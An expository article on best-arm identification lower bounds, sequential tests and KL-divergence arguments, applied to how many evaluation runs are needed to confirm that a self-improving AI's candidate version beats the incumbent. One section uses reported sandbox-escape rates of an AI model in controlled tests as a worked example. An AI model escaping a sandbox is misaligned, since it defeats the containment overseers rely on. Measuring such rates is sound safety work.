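# Best-arm identification lower bounds and the cost of confirming that a successor AI system is better

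## Testing a successor instead of proving it better

A self-improving AI system produces changed versions of itself. Each time, the system or the people who run it must decide whether to replace the version in use (the incumbent) with the changed version (the candidate). They usually decide by running both on test tasks and comparing their scores, which vary by chance with the choice of tasks and the randomness in a model's output. Best-arm identification is the branch of statistics that studies such choices. Its central problem is how few noisy observations are enough to pick the best of two or more options at a stated risk of error. Its lower bounds are theorems about the minimum number of observations that any testing method needs.

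A system that could prove its changes beneficial would not need to test them, and the best-known theoretical design for a self-improving machine relies on such proofs.

### The Gödel machine's requirement

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The initial software has a problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the possible behaviour of the environment and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. It tries pairs of replacement programs and proofs until it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that switching to the replacement at a given time has higher expected utility than continuing with the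 present code. The machine then switches to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the machine has to prove that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better, by its own utility function, than waiting for an alternative. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without computing either, and this can be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change.

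Most changes are harder to prove beneficial. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. Because its time and memory are limited, it must also pass over those whose proofs it cannot find soon enough. Schmidhuber also considers Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. On an extreme reading of the theorem, only trivial improvements would be provable. He thinks this is irrelevant to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that seems right.

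According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the obstacle for complex learning systems is obtaining the required model and proof. Randomness alone doesn't rule out a proof, because the axioms can include probability theory and the utility is already an expectation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, and nobody has axioms that would let them prove which will happen. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change on coding benchmarks.

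Schmidhuber had already used testing in his earlier success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and then undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. Ordinary machine learning has a milder version of this practice. Automated searches over model settings often rely on repeated evaluation on held-out data, as *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out. Schmidhuber presented proofs as a way to reduce testing. If the value of a behaviour is the reward it earns over a lifetime, a naive test of it takes a lifetime, so the learner can test only one program. With a proof, the learner could predict the outcome much faster. Present systems mostly cannot find such proofs, so they still have to run the tests.

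Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a weaker guarantee, a statistical certificate that covers only a declared evaluation objective, such as accuracy on a specified distribution of tasks, and not the rest of the machine's future. The certificate is valid only if the sampling assumptions hold, and even then it has a controlled probability of error.

### How often chance reverses the order

The simplest rule is to keep whichever version scores higher on a test. Suppose the incumbent's true success rate is 50% and the candidate's is 51%, and each attempts 100 tasks drawn independently. Each version's number of successes has a standard deviation of about 5, so the difference has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7.1, while the candidate's expected lead is one task. Under the normal approximation, the candidate scores higher 52.8% of the time, the two tie 5.6% of the time, and the incumbent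 scores higher 41.6% of the time, so the rule is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Running more tasks reduces the chance of a wrong ranking, but slowly. With 1,000 tasks each, the worse version still comes out ahead about 32% of the time, and with 10,000 each, about 8%. A bigger improvement is much easier to detect. If the candidate's true rate were 60%, the worse version would come out ahead only about 7% of the time with 100 tasks each.

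Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested the higher-score rule in actual self-improvement loops. Their agents rewrote their own harnesses (the prompts, memory, tools and workflows around a fixed language model) and worked on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the rule accepted were inferior. Sampling noise explains only part of this, because the loops drew on the same pool of validation tasks in every round, so later candidates could overfit to those tasks.

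### Versions as arms

The mathematics takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payout rates. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) considers K arms, where arm a is a probability distribution with mean μₐ. At each step the experimenter chooses one arm and receives an independent draw from its distribution. Here an arm is a version of the system, and a draw is the noisy score from one run, meaning one evaluation of that version on one task. The mean is the version's true score, averaged over the distribution of tasks and the randomness in its execution. The gap, Δ, is the difference between two true scores, which is 0.01 in the example above.

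The bandit model assumes that the arms stay the same during the test, so both versions have to be frozen before it begins. Wu and colleagues distinguish two cases, depending on what is being adopted. If the candidate is a trained model, a run can be as little as one new test question. If the candidate is a new training procedure that will be used again, each run means training a new model, because the relevant randomness is in training and one good model doesn't show that the procedure is good.

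A method for finding the best arm has three parts:

- a sampling rule, which picks the version to run next in the light of the results so far;
- a stopping rule, which ends the test;
- a recommendation rule, which names a version as the best.

The sampling rule is simple when there are only two versions. In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak say it is most reasonable to sample both equally often until one can be declared the winner with confidence. With many candidates, a good sampling rule can save many samples by dropping the clearly worse ones early.

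There are two standard ways to set the goal. In the fixed-confidence setting, the tester chooses an error level δ, say 5%, and tries to use as few runs as possible. The method must be δ-correct, which means that it picks the wrong version with probability at most δ whatever the true scores are, provided one version is best. (Many papers write δ-PAC, for "probably approximately correct".) A rule that always keeps the incumbent needs no runs and never promotes a bad candidate, but it is not δ-correct because it is always wrong when the candidate is better. The tester does not know the gap between the true scores in advance, so a δ-correct method has to keep sampling for longer when the results are close. The number of runs is therefore random, and the theory mostly concerns its average.

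In the fixed-budget setting, the tester sets the number of runs and tries to minimize the probability of error. This suits a team with a fixed allocation of computing time. However, the tester can't state the error probability beforehand without assuming something about the gap, because 100 runs of each version are plenty for some pairs and nearly useless for others.

### How much evidence one run carries

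The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much evidence a single run provides. The standard measure of this evidence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which we can explain using a coin.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and that in truth it is the second kind. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, and a tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. Over a series of tosses these ratios multiply, so it is convenient to take logarithms and add. Each head then contributes ln 1.2 = 0.182 in favour of the truth, and each tail ln 0.8 = −0.223, which counts against it. Heads come up 60% of the time, so the average contribution per toss is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020. That average is the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. For a true success rate p and a rival hypothesis q the formula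 is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

To make the true hypothesis 20 times as likely as its rival, the logarithms must add up to ln 20, about 3.0. At 0.020 per toss, that takes around 150 tosses on average. If the biased coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.0002 and the number of tosses rises to about 15,000. A gap one-tenth as large provides about one-hundredth of the evidence per toss, because near 50% the divergence is roughly 2(p − q)². The coin test is also easier than comparing two versions of an AI system, because it involves only one coin with two possible biases, both known, while someone comparing two versions knows neither success rate.

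The divergence is asymmetric. If a coin always lands heads, the divergence from the hypothesis that it is fair is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per toss. If the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it always lands heads, the divergence is infinite, because the first tail rules out that hypothesis. Kaufmann and colleagues derive their lower bounds from a lemma that links the expected number of draws from each arm to these divergences.

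### Finding the best version and losing little on the way

Much of the bandit literature studies how to maximize reward during sampling rather than how to identify the best arm. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) imagined a player who has two coins of unknown bias and wants to win as much as possible from n tosses, receiving a dollar for every head. He stressed that "there is no terminal decision to make", so the player never has to say which coin is better. He analysed the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it loses 50 cents in the worst case. He then showed that other rules drive the loss per toss to zero. The total loss over all tosses is now called cumulative regret.

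Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients, so every wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret should be minimised. A cosmetic cream is tested before it is sold, so the goal is a good final product. Simple regret measures this as the difference in mean between the best arm and the arm finally recommended. Offline evaluation of a candidate AI system is like testing the cream, since a failed benchmark task harms nobody and a run takes the same computing time whether it succeeds or not. Trying out a candidate on live users is closer to the medical trial.

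Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more arms, the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. A method with low cumulative regret soon stops sampling arms that look inferior, and draws each of them a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of n, the total number of draws. If it has dismissed the best arm, it is therefore slow to correct the mistake. Its simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of n, whereas sampling every arm equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially. This result applies to large n. When n is small or moderate, they find that methods that minimise cumulative regret can do better than equal sampling.

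Simple regret also differs from the probability of error because it accounts for the size of the mistake. With two versions, its expected value is the gap between them times the probability of choosing the worse one. In the example of 50% against 51%, suppose we choose the version with the higher score on 100 tasks and toss a coin to settle ties. We would choose the worse version 44% of the time, so the expected regret is about 0.44 percentage points. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many such decisions are made in a row and on whether anyone needs to know that the change was an improvement.

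### From grain yields to bandits

The identification problem is older than its current name. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to agricultural and clinical research, where experimenters usually tested whether several grains had the same yield or several drugs the same effect. When the data ruled that out, they still had to find out which one was best. Paulson raised this question in 1949. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, made it a design problem by asking how many observations to take from each population, given the desired probability of a correct ranking and the differences between means that matter.

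Bechhofer had to specify a difference because no fixed amount of data can keep both kinds of error small when two means can be arbitrarily close. As the means approach each other, the chance of wrongly naming the first option better and the chance of wrongly failing to do so add up to nearly one. He therefore introduced an indifference zone, in which the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and requires a guarantee only when the true difference is at least that large. This difference appears below as the smallest gap of interest, ε.

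Field experiments took so long that researchers ran them in batches. In 1964 Paulson proposed a procedure that discards options one by one as results come in, and sequential methods spread in the 1990s, when computer simulation made observations quick to collect. Bandit models developed separately, from Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials through Robbins to a large theory of regret. Machine-learning researchers turned seriously to identification in the 2000s, publishing an elimination procedure in 2002 and, in 2004, a lower bound that the procedure matched to within a logarithmic factor. Their assumptions suit AI evaluation because they often require only that scores be bounded, as they are when each task is passed or failed, whereas ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed observations with unknown variance. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*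 (2026), which deals with machine-learning models, still begins its history of selection guarantees with Bechhofer's indifference zone.

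## The fewest runs that can separate two versions

Suppose again that the candidate succeeds on 51% of tasks and the incumbent on 50%, and that the tester accepts a 5% chance of naming the wrong version. Any δ-correct procedure then needs at least about 42,400 runs on average across both versions, no matter how the tester chooses which version to run next and when to stop. Because this is an average, a single test may finish sooner if the early results happen to be lopsided, or it may take much longer.

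The minimum follows from a theorem by Kaufmann and colleagues. Its proof uses little more than the idea of evidence per run. Statisticians call the method a change of measure because it calculates the probability of one event under two different assumptions.

### A world with the order reversed

We can compare the situation above, the actual world, with a reversed world in which the candidate's true rate is slightly below 50.5% and the incumbent's is slightly above it, so that the incumbent is better. The two worlds produce very similar results. In 1,000 runs of the candidate, the tester would expect 510 successes in the actual world and 505 in the reversed world, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both.

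The tester does not know which world is the real one, so a δ-correct procedure has to be reliable in both. The probability that it names the candidate must be at least 95% in the actual world, where that answer is right, and at most 5% in the reversed world, where it is wrong. The procedure follows the same rules in both worlds and uses only the results of the runs, so these probabilities can differ that much only if the results carry enough evidence about which world produced them.

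The tester can measure that evidence by keeping a running total of logarithms, as with the biased coin, with the actual world as the truth and the reversed world as the rival hypothesis. A success by the candidate adds ln(0.51/0.505), or about 0.00985, and a failure subtracts about 0.01015. The candidate succeeds 51% of the time in the actual world, so each of its runs adds 0.00005 on average. For the incumbent, failures favour the actual world, so they add to the total and successes subtract from it, but the average gain is again 0.00005. A single result moves the total up or down by about 0.01, which is 200 times the average gain.

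How large is the total, on average, when the test ends? The number of runs is random and may depend on the results, but an identity due to Abraham Wald still allows us to multiply averages. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of runs of the candidate and the incumbent, and KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences of each version's actual distribution from its reversed one, then

average total evidence = E[N₁] × KL₁ + E[N₂] × KL₂,

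where E stands for the average in the actual world. The identity requires only that the tester decides when to stop without knowing future results. Clever scheduling cannot raise the yield of a run, because the next run of a given version carries the same average evidence whatever came before it.

### How much evidence a verdict needs

Write L for the total evidence at the end of a test. By the definition of L, the probability of any particular sequence of results in the reversed world is its probability in the actual world multiplied by e^(−L). Adding up all the sequences that end with the candidate named gives

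P′ = P × (average of e^(−L) over those tests),

where P is the probability of naming the candidate in the actual world and P′ is the probability of naming it in the reversed world. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The average of L over these tests must therefore be at least ln(P/P′). With P = 0.95 and P′ = 0.05, that is ln 19, or 2.94.

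The same reasoning shows that L averages at least ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, in the tests that end with the incumbent named, so the evidence in these tests may favor the wrong version. They make up 5% of all tests in the actual world, so the overall average of L is at least 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65.

Lemma 1 in Kaufmann and colleagues is the general form of this calculation. For two versions it reads

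E[N₁] × KL₁ + E[N₂] × KL₂ ≥ KL(P, P′).

The right-hand side is the coin formula, which they write as d(P, P′), applied to the two verdicts instead of heads and tails. The lemma makes intuitive sense because a verdict is a summary of the data, and we can't distinguish two worlds better with a summary than with the data themselves. For a δ-correct procedure, P is at least 1 − δ and P′ is at most δ. The divergence grows as the two probabilities move apart, so the evidence must reach at least KL(1 − δ, δ).

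Kaufmann and colleagues then replace KL(1 − δ, δ) with the simpler, smaller expression ln(1/(2.4δ)). At δ = 0.05 this equals 2.12 instead of 2.65, which lowers the bound by a fifth. The reduction shrinks as δ does, to about an eighth at δ = 0.001. The run counts below use the simpler expression, as in the published theorem, unless marked otherwise. Without the simplification, the minimum of 42,400 runs would rise to about 53,000.

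### Why both scores should move

The inequality holds for every reversed world, so the strongest bound comes from the one that is hardest to tell from the actual world. To get a number of runs from it, note that the evidence cannot exceed the total number of runs multiplied by the larger of the two divergences. This gives the main result, Theorem 6:

E[N₁ + N₂] ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)) / c,

where c is the smallest value that the larger of KL₁ and KL₂ can take over all reversed worlds. If the procedure runs both versions equally often, the average of KL₁ and KL₂ takes the place of the larger one.

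Earlier proofs, including Lai and Robbins's 1985 lower bound on regret, changed one arm at a time. In the example, this means lowering the candidate from 51% to just under 50% and leaving the incumbent alone. Each candidate run then provides 0.0002 of evidence, four times as much as before, because the candidate has moved twice as far and the evidence grows with the square of the distance. Incumbent runs provide none, because the incumbent hasn't changed. The candidate therefore needs at least 2.12/0.0002 = 10,600 runs. Raising the incumbent to just over 51% instead gives the same minimum for the incumbent, so the one-arm argument requires at least 21,200 runs in total, half the number from Theorem 6.

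A procedure that stopped after 10,600 runs of each version would satisfy both of those one-arm conditions and still not be δ-correct. Its 21,200 runs would provide only 1.06 of evidence for distinguishing the actual scores from a case where both versions score close to 50.5%. By Lemma 1, the procedure must then err at least 17% of the time in one of the two cases. When both scores move to a common middle value, each moves only half as far, so each run provides less evidence of the change. Kaufmann and colleagues show that for pass/fail scores, and for other families of distributions with a single parameter, this always gives a stronger bound than moving one score at a time.

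A world with two nearly tied versions determines how many runs are needed to detect a full one-point gap because the tester does not know the size of the gap. A tester who knew that one version scored 50% and the other 51%, but not which was which, would only have to rule out the reverse assignment of scores. Each version's score would then differ by a full point between the two possible worlds, so each run would provide 0.0002 nats of information and the bound would fall to 10,600 runs in total.

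A test of fixed size can also use fewer than 42,400 runs if the gap really is one point. With about 13,500 runs of each version, 27,000 in all, the better version comes out ahead 95% of the time. But if the gap were a tenth of a point, the same test would pick the worse version about 43% of the time. It is not δ-correct, so the theorem does not apply to it. A δ-correct test needs many of its runs to guarantee its error rate without assuming anything about the size of the gap.

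### Scores with Gaussian noise

Some runs give a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. For example, each run in a test of a training procedure trains a new model and records its benchmark result. Suppose these scores follow Gaussian distributions with known standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

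The reversed world that is hardest to rule out makes the two divergences equal. To do this, the means must meet at the point that divides the gap in the ratio σ₁ to σ₂, because a noisier version can move further before its runs give the change away. Every run then carries Δ²/(2(σ₁ + σ₂)²), and the bound becomes

E[N₁ + N₂] ≥ (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ²) × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

If the two standard deviations are equal, the first factor is 8σ²/Δ². Suppose that repeating a training procedure gives results with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Confirming that a new procedure is one point better, at δ = 0.05, then takes at least 17 training runs across both procedures. Confirming an improvement of half a point takes at least 68 runs, and confirming a tenth of a point takes at least about 1,700. For a large model, even 17 complete training runs may cost far more than anyone would spend on the question.

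Each version should get runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores, so the noisier version gets more. If the candidate's scores have twice the standard deviation of the incumbent's, the candidate should get two-thirds of the runs. Splitting the runs equally raises the bound by only 11% in this case, and it can never more than double the bound.

### Pass or fail

In pass/fail tasks the amount of noise depends on the success rate. For true rates p and q and equal numbers of runs, the least evidence per run is

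I∗ = H((p + q)/2) − ½[H(p) + H(q)], where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how unpredictable a pass/fail result is. It is largest at a pass rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. I∗ is the entropy at the average of the two versions' pass rates minus the average of their entropies, so it is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

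For two close rates near μ, I∗ is approximately Δ²/(8μ(1 − μ)). This is the Gaussian expression with σ² = μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass/fail result. Near 50%, I∗ is about Δ²/2, so a one-point gap gives 0.00005 per run, and dividing 2.12 by this gives the 42,400 runs. Detecting the same gap takes far fewer runs near the ends of the scale, where an improvement from 98% to 99% takes at least about 2,500.

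Strictly, I∗ gives a bound only for procedures that run both versions equally often. On pass/fail tasks, running one version more often than the other could save almost no runs. The possible saving is negligible for pass rates of 50% and 51%, and under 2% even for rates as far apart as 3% and 39%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend equal sampling for pass/fail scores.

### What a smaller gap or a smaller risk costs

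The table gives the minimum average number of runs, for both versions together, when the incumbent's true success rate is 50%.

| Candidate's true rate | Gap | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 420 | 740 | 1,190 |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,700 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| 51% | 1 point | 42,400 | 74,600 | 120,600 |
| 50.1% | 0.1 point | 4.2 million | 7.5 million | 12.1 million |

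Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. Lowering the error probability δ adds far fewer. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, less than triples the number of runs, and for a one-point gap every further tenfold cut adds about 46,000. By the same formula, a team with four times 42,400 runs could detect either a half-point gap at δ = 0.05 or a one-point gap with an error probability below one in 10,000.

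The formula also gives a lower limit on the gap that a given budget could resolve. Near 50% and at δ = 0.05, a δ-correct procedure that averages 1,000 runs needs a gap of at least 6.5 points. An average of 10,000 runs requires at least 2.1 points, and 100,000 runs at least 0.65.

These counts assume that every run uses a freshly drawn task. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed when their outcomes tend to agree. With more than two versions, the tester needs evidence about each rival, which raises the total.

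### How close known procedures come

The lower bound holds at every δ and does not rely on large samples. Most results showing that some procedure needs no more runs than the bound apply only in the limit as δ approaches zero.

For Gaussian scores with known standard deviations, Kaufmann and colleagues give a procedure called α-elimination. It divides the runs between the versions in proportion to their standard deviations and stops when one version's lead in average score exceeds a threshold that falls as runs accumulate. They prove that the procedure is δ-correct and that, as δ approaches zero, its average number of runs divided by ln(1/δ) approaches 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ². The lower bound has the same factor, so no δ-correct procedure can do better in this limit.

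An error level of 5% is far from the limit. For equal variances, the same paper gives a tighter threshold, proved for δ up to 0.1, and the rule also works for pass/fail scores. In the 50% and 51% example, the expected lead of one point passes this threshold after about 200,000 runs, nearly five times the published lower bound. Part of the difference comes from checking the results after every pair of runs, since each check is another opportunity for a convincing lead to appear by chance. The true minimum for this example therefore lies between 53,000 runs, the bound without the simplification, and roughly 200,000.

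The lower end of that range may be nearer the truth. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a lower threshold that they believe is safe but had not fully proved to be. The expected lead would pass it after about 110,000 runs. In a million simulated tests on a Gaussian problem of the same difficulty, with means 0.01 apart and a variance of 0.25, this threshold kept the error rate below δ. An older threshold with a full proof took about three times as long. An even lower threshold, suitable for checking the results only once, at a time chosen in advance, sometimes let the error rate exceed δ.

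For pass/fail scores, there is a wider gap between the lower bound and the number of runs proven to be enough. The natural rule multiplies the number of runs so far by I∗, calculated from the observed success rates, and stops when the product passes a threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that one version of this rule is δ-correct and needs, for very small δ, at most twice as many runs as the lower bound. They conjecture that a lower threshold would remove the factor of two. A simpler rule uses only the difference between the observed rates. In simulations, the two rules performed almost identically when the success rates were 50% and 51%, but the rule based on I∗ needed noticeably fewer runs when they were 10% and 20%. The simpler rule treats every result as though it were as noisy as a result at 50%, which wastes runs when success or failure is rare.

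### Three rates of unwanted behaviour

The same formula applies when developers want to know whether a new version misbehaves less often, with "pass" replaced by "misbehaves". A recent example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards that make it suitable for general release.

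Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes, environments meant to limit what a model can use. The number of runs needed for such a finding depends on the escape rates being compared. Suppose, for illustration, that an old version escapes in 39% of scenarios, the incumbent in 3.3% and the candidate in 3.1%, and that each scenario is an independent run. At δ = 0.05, separating the candidate from the old version then takes at least about 19 runs, nine or ten of each, while separating it from the incumbent takes at least 131,000.

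The gap between the candidate and the incumbent is about 180 times smaller than the gap between the candidate and the old version. If only the gap mattered, separating the candidate from the incumbent would take about 32,000 times as many runs. The actual ratio is about 7,000, because results vary less when both rates are close to 3%. The comparison with the old version needs the exact form of I∗, because the approximation gives 22 runs instead of 19.

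Very little data is therefore enough to support a fall from 39% to 3.1%. Ranking the candidate and the incumbent takes much more. If each attempted 1,000 scenarios, the assumed rates would give an average of 31 cases for one and 33 for the other, but the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 8. A tester could reasonably call the two rates similar, but could not say which version was better.

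Differences in capability can be much easier to confirm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Telling these rates apart takes at least about 300 runs. Testing each model once on every vulnerability takes 3,658 runs, which at that level of performance could at best resolve a gap of about 2.4 percentage points.

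Improvements in safety become harder to confirm as the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer, even if each new version achieves the same relative reduction. If a candidate halves a low rate p, I∗ is about 0.042p, so the minimum at δ = 0.05 is about 50/p runs. Confirming the improvement therefore takes about 1,500 runs if p is 3.3%, 50,000 if it is one in 1,000, and 50 million if it is one in a million. In all three cases the tester would expect to see between 35 and 40 instances of the behaviour, but it takes more runs to see that many when the behaviour is rarer.

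## Choosing the hypothesis and the rule for stopping

The 42,400-run minimum applies to a tester who wants to name the better version correctly whatever the size of the gap. A tester can answer a narrower question about the same one-point improvement with less than a third as many runs. The table uses the same example of a candidate at 51% and an incumbent at 50%, with fresh tasks for every run and a 5% risk of error in either direction.

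| What the tester has to decide | Method | Runs, both versions together |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gap +1 point or −1 point? | SPRT | about 13,000 on average |
| Is the gap +1 point or −1 point? | Fixed-size test | about 27,000 every time |
| Is the gap zero or +1 point? | SPRT | about 53,000 on average |
| Which version is better, whatever the gap? | Any δ-correct procedure | at least 42,400 on average |

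The SPRT is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

### Wald's test

Suppose the tester knows that one version succeeds on 51% of tasks and the other on 50%, but not which is which. The tester runs both versions in turn and keeps a running total of the evidence for "the candidate is better" against "the incumbent is better". When both versions succeed or both fail, the total doesn't change. When only the candidate succeeds, the total rises by ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, and when only the incumbent succeeds, it falls by 0.04. The test ends when the total reaches 2.94 in either direction, which happens as soon as one version has 74 more successes than the other. The tester then concludes that the version with more successes is better.

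The threshold of 2.94 is ln 19. Any sequence of results that ends exactly at the upper threshold is 19 times as likely if the candidate is better as if the incumbent is, and the reverse holds at the lower threshold. Together, these ratios imply that each error has a probability of 5%. More generally, if α is the accepted chance of wrongly promoting the candidate and β the accepted chance of wrongly rejecting it, the thresholds are ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)).

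Reaching a verdict at this error level takes 2.65 units of evidence on average, and each run supplies 0.0002, so the test needs about 13,000 runs on average. Garivier and Kaufmann (2019) recall in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses* that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average under either hypothesis.

The fixed-size test takes twice as many runs on average because it completes all 27,000 even when the evidence passes 19 to 1 early on. The difference grows as the allowed error level falls. At 0.1%, the SPRT averages about 34,000 runs and the fixed-size test needs about 95,000. Kaufmann and colleagues give a ratio of four as δ approaches zero. The SPRT needs fewer runs only on average, and a single SPRT can take more runs than the fixed-size test.

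Deciding between no gain and a one-point gain is harder because the two hypotheses are one point apart instead of two. Each run supplies a quarter as much evidence, so the average number of runs rises to 53,000. This matches the δ-correct minimum calculated without the published simplification, because the hardest alternative to rule out there is also a near-tie.

The tester doesn't have to believe that the gain is exactly zero or one point. If the true gain is two points, this SPRT promotes the candidate almost every time, after about 20,000 runs on average. If the candidate is a point worse, the test takes just as long and promotes it less than one time in 5,000. The test is slowest when the gain is half a point. It then takes about 87,000 runs on average, and either verdict is equally likely.

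### When the versions are equal

A change that makes no difference is the worst case for a δ-correct procedure. Suppose both versions succeed on exactly 50% of tasks. Over any given number of runs, the results would look almost the same if the candidate were worse by a tiny enough margin. The procedure may name a worse candidate at most 5% of the time, so the same limit holds when the versions are equal. By the same argument, it may name the incumbent at most 5% of the time. In at least 90% of tests, it therefore names neither and never stops.

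Garivier and Kaufmann conclude that δ-correct identification "is not really well-posed" and recommend a tolerance, ε, the smallest gap of interest. The procedure may then name any version whose true score is within ε of the best, and only a choice worse than that counts as an error. For two versions with Gaussian scores and equal variance σ², they show that the average cost for very small δ is about

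8σ²/(Δ + ε)² × ln(1/δ),

which stays finite when Δ is zero.

This gives a more useful interpretation of the test in the table that needs the fewest runs. With ε set to one point, the SPRT between −1 and +1 is valid for every gap near 50%, because its error probability falls as the gap grows beyond one point. The tester doesn't need to know the gap but must be indifferent to gaps smaller than one point. When the versions are tied, the test takes about 22,000 runs on average.

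But the same test promotes a useless change half the time, and a candidate that is half a point worse 19% of the time. A team that adopts one change after another may not want to accept either. It can instead test no gain against a one-point gain, so that the test is designed to reject useless changes, but this takes four times as much testing when the true improvement is one point.

### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

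Many testers run a batch of tasks, compute a p-value, and run another batch if the result isn't convincing, rather than using a sequential test. A p-value is the probability that two equal versions would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. When the versions are equal and the tester declares a winner whenever the p-value falls below 5%, the probability of a false winner is 5% with one look at the data, 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten, and about 25% with twenty.

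The chance of a false positive keeps rising towards 100% as the tester keeps checking. The lead of one version over an equal one is a random walk whose typical size after t steps is proportional to √t, and the 5% significance threshold is a fixed multiple of √t. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the walk keeps returning to distances close to √(2t ln ln t), in units of the standard deviation of one step. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t, so a tester who keeps checking is certain to find a "significant" difference between identical versions.

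A threshold that is safe at every look, with no lower limit on the gap, must therefore grow at least this fast, and small gaps become slightly more expensive to detect. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, give the exact form, which comes from a theorem by Farrell. For Gaussian observations with variance 1, the average number needed to tell whether an unknown mean is above or below zero cannot stay below

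(2 − 4δ) × ln ln(1/Δ²)/Δ²

as the gap Δ shrinks to zero. Their heuristic explanation is that the expected lead, tΔ, has to overtake √(2t ln ln t).

The extra factor grows slowly. As the gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, the double logarithm rises from 2.2 to 2.6, while 1/Δ² rises a hundredfold. The result describes the limit as the gap approaches zero, so it does not raise the minimum of 42,400 runs for a one-point gap. A tester who sets ε in advance avoids the factor, because gaps smaller than ε no longer matter.

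### Stopping without known scores

The SPRT between −1 and +1 is inefficient when the improvement is large. If the candidate is ten points better, the test still requires a lead of 74 successes, which takes about 1,500 runs, while the lower bound for a ten-point gap is 420. The generalized likelihood ratio rule adapts to the size of the gap. It divides the probability of the results under the best-fitting scores by their probability under the best-fitting scores for which the leading version is no better than its rival. For Gaussian scores with equal variances σ², the logarithm of this ratio is t × (observed gap)²/(8σ²) after t runs in total.

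Because the rule picks the scores that fit best, it makes chance leads look more convincing than they are, and it also has to remain valid at every look. The threshold must allow for both. For δ = 0.05 and t = 100,000, the three thresholds that Kaufmann and colleagues simulated have these values:

| Threshold | Value | Runs until an expected one-point lead passes it |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1/δ), suitable for a single look | 3.0 | 60,000 |
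| ln((1 + ln t)/δ) | 5.5 | 110,000 |
| ln(t/δ), from Robbins | 14.5 | 313,000 |

Of the three thresholds, only the single-look one had an error rate above δ in those simulations. Robbins's threshold roughly tripled the length of the tests because ln t keeps growing through a long test, while ln ln t barely changes.

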